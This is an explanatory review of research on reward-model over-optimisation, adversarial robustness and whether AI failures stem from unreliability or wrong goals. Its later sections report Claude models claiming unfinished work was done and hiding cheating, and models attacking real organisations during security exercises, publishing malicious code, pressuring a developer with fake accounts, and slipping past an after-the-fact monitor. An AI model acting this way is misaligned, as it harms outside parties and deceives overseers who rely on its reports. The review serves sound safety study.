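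- Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier opponents. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use. It lost to the same kind of attack.

Searching further ahead helped the defenders, but one opponent still won 42% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender used 65,536 steps of search per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring of stones. People found each variation about equally easy to defend against, but the programs' defences against one variation worked poorly against the others.

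These results also show that a defence can easily look better than it is. The first two defences would have passed any test that used only known attacks, but failed once somebody trained a new opponent against them. Gleave and colleagues divide defences into those that researchers have broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a similarly weak test, because it does not measure what happens when a system searches for the model's mistakes.

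### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed that training on human feedback requires an adversarially robust reward model. Developers can keep asking people to compare the chatbot's latest responses and update the reward model with those comparisons. If the chatbot in the invented example starts writing 300-word answers, people will prefer shorter ones, and the reward model will learn to score long answers lower. It can remain badly wrong about 2,000-word answers as long as the chatbot does not write any. Greenblatt therefore considered poor robustness equivalent to needing more human feedback, and he expected more capable models to need less feedback.

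Developers also usually penalise drift. If r(y) is the learned score, the chatbot trains on

r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A response earns less if the chatbot has become much more likely to write it than the original model was.

Gleave accepted that the reward model does not have to end up robust, as long as the system it trains turns out well. But Gleave thought the amount of feedback needed could grow exponentially if people had to correct most mistakes one by one. The danger would be greatest when developers tried to train a system well beyond human ability. Such training would take much more reinforcement learning than bringing out skills the model already has, and people might not supply comparisons fast enough.

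The Go experiments support part of each view. In the nine-round contest, each defender usually learned to beat the opponent it had just trained against, which is roughly what Greenblatt needs from a reward model. But the final defender lost to an opponent that trained at length against a fixed copy of it. A reward model is in the same position if developers stop updating it and keep optimising against it.

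Greenblatt also suggested that developers could avoid the problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this would only hide the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports Gleave's view. It reports that such methods also over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well.

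### When fresh feedback is enough

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether fresh feedback reduces over-optimisation. They trained a small language model for four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Before each round, they collected new comparisons of the model's latest responses and trained a new reward model. With only one round, the quality of responses collapsed once the model had drifted far enough from its starting point. With four rounds, quality declined much less, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

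Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns. If developers split a total drift of d into k equal rounds, the true score rises by

βd log k

so four rounds instead of one add 1.39βd, and doubling the number again to eight adds only another 0.69βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, success also depended on restarting each round from the original model. When they continued from the latest version instead, models that had over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Gleave had similarly proposed undoing the latest stretch of training and repeating it with the corrected reward model. This takes more feedback and computation, but the final system never earns rewards for the behaviour that people rejected.

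The amount of feedback may still be a serious obstacle. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on how much a model can improve using M comparisons and a drift of at most K, measured by KL divergence. If σ is the spread of true quality among responses and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the improvement is at most

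σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot raise this limit. Each extra unit of useful drift therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, the kind of exponential growth that worried Gleave. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons, the best achievable quality did grow very slowly, much more like √(log M) than M or √M. But the theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues did not determine what happens when developers choose new comparisons as training proceeds, which is the case Greenblatt had in mind.

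The drift penalty is useful but crude. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better quality for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. KL divergence also gives little weight to rare behaviour. If a model's rate of harmful responses rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, with everything else unchanged, the KL divergence increases by only about 0.006, whereas choosing the best of ten responses adds 1.4. A penalty that allows ordinary improvement could therefore permit a large increase in rare, dangerous behaviour.

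Fresh feedback also fails if people misjudge what they see. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, people trained a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. More comparisons of that kind would have reinforced the mistake. Greenblatt agreed that people must not be fooled, but considered this a different problem from the reward model's robustness. None of these over-optimisation experiments can measure whether people are fooled, because they all use a stronger AI model's judgement as the truth.

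Finally, Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed about the consequences of a system exploiting its reward model. Greenblatt expected such a system to be a disappointing product rather than a dangerous one, and thought companies would have strong reasons to fix it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could give the system a tendency to work against people, and that later corrections might only teach it to hide that tendency. Evidence since then gives this worry some support, because training on examples of reward hacking can cause misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. Wolf and colleagues' failed recoveries are weaker support, because they seem to have come from the model's responses becoming less varied, not from concealment.

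### Whether larger models help

Larger reward models withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In their formula for choosing the best of n responses, halving β while α stays the same doubles both the highest quality the model can reach and the distance d at which it gets there. Larger reward models also generally learned faster from additional comparisons, as Greenblatt expected, but every size needed about 2,000 comparisons before it did much better than guessing. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from the larger of two reward models.

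Increasing the size of the system in training seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes and found about the same amount of over-optimisation in both. Yang and colleagues saw scores decline at all three sizes they tested. In scientific training, the average score late in training was below its peak by 15.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 21.6 for the 4-billion model and 17.1 for the 8-billion model.

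These trends may not continue. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves could stop holding for models that can. Scale has helped less against deliberate attacks. In Ren and colleagues' tests, more capable chatbots were no better at resisting jailbreaks. Gleave and colleagues proposed measuring whether robustness improves as quickly as general ability. If it improves more slowly, overseers will become easier for the systems they train to exploit, even though each new overseer is more robust than the last.

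### Robust overseers or methods that tolerate faults

The 2026 post *The Hammer and the Nuke* claims to identify which robustness methods matter for alignment. It considers an AI system that could tamper with the hardware that records its reward. Adversarial training prepares a system for an opponent who corrupts its reward to make it do badly, and the post correctly points out that such a system might still welcome corruption in its favour. It then argues that the useful methods are those that guarantee *invariance*, meaning that the system acts the same way whatever its reward channel shows:

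π(a | e, c) = π(a | e, c′)

Here a is an action, e is the state of the rest of the world, and c and c′ are any two states of the reward channel. According to the post, a system like this has no incentive to tamper, because tampering would not change its behaviour.

That step is wrong. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for cleaning, or 10 per step for setting its reward register to the maximum. Always setting the register to the maximum does not depend on what the register shows, so this rule satisfies the definition, and it earns the most points. Invariance stops the robot from reacting to its reward channel but does not remove the incentive to tamper with it. The post therefore does not show that methods with guaranteed invariance contribute to alignment while adversarial training does not.

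Gleave and colleagues were more hopeful about alignment methods that still work when a helper makes mistakes than about making helpers robust, since many researchers had made only modest progress on adversarial robustness. Developers could use several independent helpers, limit what the main system can learn about them, and keep audit results out of training. Yang and colleagues give a modest example, which changes the training without improving the judge. At each step, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. In the largest model's scientific training, this raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, though the score in that run still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

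Some faults may also be harmless enough to leave alone. Gleave and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose reward model gives it 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. The stickers could delay the passengers but would give the car no incentive to crash. Greenblatt similarly argued that preventing catastrophic acts requires only a reward model that never gives a very bad output a decent score. This goal is much narrower than being right about everything, though the Go programs kept losing to one kind of attack even after their developers had trained them against it.

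## Whether capable systems fail through unreliability or through wrong goals

Reliability research helps most with failures that vary from one attempt to the next. If an AI agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of ten, its developers can run it several times and compare the results, or have a second system check its work. Running it again does not help if it deletes the same file every time because it is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Reliability work therefore addresses more of the long-term risk if the failures of capable systems are mostly inconsistent than if they are mostly consistent.

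### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is inconsistent. They gave each model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions:

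error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A model that makes the same mistakes every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent scores close to 1. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and variance with being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

The split has a practical use, because averaging several answers reduces only the variance. With E independent answers,

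error = bias² + variance/E

If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the error from 0.4 to 0.13. If the figures are swapped, it cuts the error only to 0.31. Hägele and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions and confirmed that variance falls in this way. Agents often can't average over repeated attempts, because they can't undo actions such as real payments.

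The main tests were graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being shut down. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all now far behind the best models. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they measured error with KL divergence instead of squared distance, and let the leading models give a probability for each option so that an unsure model did not have to pick one at random. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time they repeated a question about being disconnected.

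In all the main tests, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. One critic replied that a long argument can make more of the answer choices seem plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it. If so, the comparison reflects the questions as much as the models. Telling models to reason for longer slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests length itself is not the cause.

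As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

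### What the measure can reveal about goals

A single unit test, an automatic check that one part of a program works, shows what error-incoherence measures. Suppose a model's code passes the test with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average score is p, which falls short of a perfect score by 1 − p. Therefore

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

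error-incoherence = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

| Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it does not depend on why the model fails. A model that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99 whether its failures are careless slips or deliberate sabotage at random moments, and one that never passes scores 0 whether it cannot write the code or has some reason not to.

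The measure becomes more informative when researchers pool many tests, as Hägele and colleagues did. If all tests count equally, it is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

The pooled measure of error-incoherence can distinguish between two models that each pass 90% of ten tests on average. If one model has a 90% chance of passing each test, its error-incoherence is 0.9. If the other always passes the same nine tests and always fails the tenth, its error-incoherence is 0. The measure does not show why the second model always fails the same test. The model may lack a piece of knowledge, or it may be pursuing a different goal.

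Error-incoherence can also rise when a model becomes less erratic. The consistency score C in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the same variance without dividing it by the error. If a model's pass rate on every task rises from 90% to 99%, C rises from 0.64 to 0.96 because the model is much more dependable, and error-incoherence rises from 0.90 to 0.99 because the few errors it still makes are less predictable.

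### Criticism and revision

The study came from a research fellowship run by Anthropic. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blogger who writes as RobertM objected that the study's technical term "incoherence" invited readers to think of the word's ordinary sense. By the study's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent", but that would not be a reason to expect it to avoid pursuing goals that conflict with people's interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

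RobertM also argued that the paper emphasised a few exceptions, since in most experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. In the optimisation experiment, the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence about how often capable systems would have wrong goals. RobertM also thought the paper in effect assumes that systems are not deceptive. A system that was hiding its goal would presumably answer the test questions correctly, so the goal would add nothing to either part of its error.

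The researchers replied that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had confused people. They had measured whether a model makes the same errors across repeated attempts, not whether the errors within one attempt are related. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and its summary now describes "an inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and this measure.

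The revised paper still predicts that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The experiments support this only weakly. They show that errors vary a lot on long tasks with known right answers, but most of those errors would be harmless, and the prediction is about rare and very harmful ones.

Hägele and colleagues recommend more safety research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, rather than on reliability. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. Their reason is that they expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, while the second gap could remain and become the main source of error. They believe their tests had no meaningful gap of the second kind, so the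 results do not measure how large it is elsewhere.

Another critic argued that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier. It may never look for information that would have revealed a danger. Or it may have everything it needs and still act badly because its values are wrong for that situation. The critic suggested repeating the instruction just before the decision and giving the agent a way to ask for more information, then attributing any remaining failures to bad values. The critic expected forgotten instructions to explain most failures but ran no experiments.

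### Work that only looks finished

Most evidence about how newer models fail comes from people who use them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes an AI safety researcher's experience over several months of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks, many of them hard to check. The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished, played down problems, and cheated without making that clear.

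In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its functions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model reported that it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked whether it had made the change, the model acknowledged that it had not.

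Lack of skill explains some of this, and the researcher was often unsure whether a particular flaw was a problem of capability or of alignment. But the models could usually identify the missing work when asked. The errors also mostly favoured the model, whereas carelessness alone would have led some reports to understate what the model had achieved. The researcher almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

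Failures like these can look consistent or inconsistent depending on what researchers score. Suppose an agent has a ten-part job, skips one part at random in each run, and always reports that it did all ten. Scoring the ten parts gives an error-incoherence of 0.9, but scoring whether the report is true gives 0, because the agent fails that test every time.

The researcher calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking". On this account, the models have learned many habits that make work look successful, mainly because training rewarded such work on tasks that were hard to grade. They do not have a single coherent goal and are not deliberately sabotaging anything. This counts as a wrong goal in a loose sense, since the models aim at something other than what their users want. The problem is not mainly that they fail to recognise unfamiliar situations, because the same habits were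 rewarded in training.

Ordinary reliability measures helped only partly. The researcher made the models complete a checklist before stopping, but they sometimes declared it complete when it wasn't. Reviews by a separate copy of the model found many problems, but misleading reports fooled some reviewers. Combining such measures and tailoring them to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

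The researcher gave a 70% chance that these exact behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, partly because such behaviours make the product worse, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Similar behaviour seemed very likely to persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it, including much safety research. This evidence comes mostly from one person's experience with two models, on tasks chosen to push them to their limits, so it is better evidence about the kind of failure than about how common it is.

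### Attacks on real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

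- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used what it gained to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.
- An internal research model lost its target when a machine shut down automatically. It concluded that the internet was a replica and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name.
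- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for quitting did not work, and it went on to attack a third party.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm.

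Lack of skill does not explain the incident well. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. But during the incident, the model pursued one plan through many setbacks in a run of more than 1,800 actions. Error-incoherence does not measure this kind of consistency within a single attempt. Greater skill would probably have made the attack more effective.

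Mythos 5 could also recognise a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was deciding whether the internet was real. A detector that only alerted these models to an unfamiliar environment might therefore have helped little, because they already had strong evidence and explained it away.

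Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with some of the information changed, much as the critic of the "hot mess" study had proposed. The table shows how often each model stopped or left the real target alone. The replays differed in length and starting point, so the figures can be compared only within each model.

| Model | Change to the replay | Stopped or stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | 0% |
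| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before acting | 90% |
| Research model | None | 5.5% |
| Research model | Statement in its reasoning that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Research model | Statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | More evidence that the company was real | 33% |
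| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | Direct instruction that access was prohibited | 100% |

The effect of timing on Mythos 5 supports the idea that agents lose track of instructions, and Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions gave it a kind of momentum. But missing information was only part of the problem. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

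Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but did not check whether it had permission, a question that came up in only 1.5% of replays. The research model seems to have stopped by chance, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

None of the four models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. In these respects the incidents were unlike the takeovers that many safety researchers fear. The goal was still wrong in an important way, because the developers wanted the task done without harming outsiders and the models gave that condition too little weight.

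### Training, safeguards and newer models

Distribution shift may have contributed to the incidents in another way. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, so the conclusion "this isn't real" is usually correct during training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used this conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of its training episodes. An agent that learns this excuse does little damage in a simulation but a lot outside one, much as the CoinRun agent did well by running right until somebody moved the coin. Anthropic did not establish that this caused the incidents, and it found no single cause. The behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on.

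Anthropic identified one probable contributor. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that were impossible by design, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It instead released a version that was trained without those tasks and differed in other ways, because employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). This training affects whether a model stops when it can't complete a task, so it is both reliability work and alignment work. Anthropic's choice to release the more usable version is also a reason to doubt that commercial pressure always favours such work.

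Another Anthropic experiment supports Hägele and colleagues' concern about badly specified rewards. In a simplified simulation of a separate incident, none of eight released models attacked an outside company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to game its rewards attacked one in 38% of runs.

Safeguards that did not change the models' goals could have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. When it gave the research model a working way to abandon the task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, but one that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the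 model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about half.

Anthropic then built simulated exercises with the same kind of trap and ran them 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If avoiding severe harm counts as a single test, the models' error-incoherence scores are 0.18, 0.69 and 0.67, respectively. The safer models score as more incoherent because they fail less often.

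Their failures were also more regular than those scores suggest. In every run where the newer models caused severe harm, they had first written that their surroundings were fake. A model with a fixed rule, such as one allowing harm in simulations, will behave inconsistently if its judgement about what is real varies from run to run. Making that judgement more reliable or changing the rule would reduce the harm. However, the exercises really were simulations, and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates may not apply to ordinary use.

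In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, such behaviour occurred without a faulty set-up. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Greenblatt and Pan had raised the same doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results.
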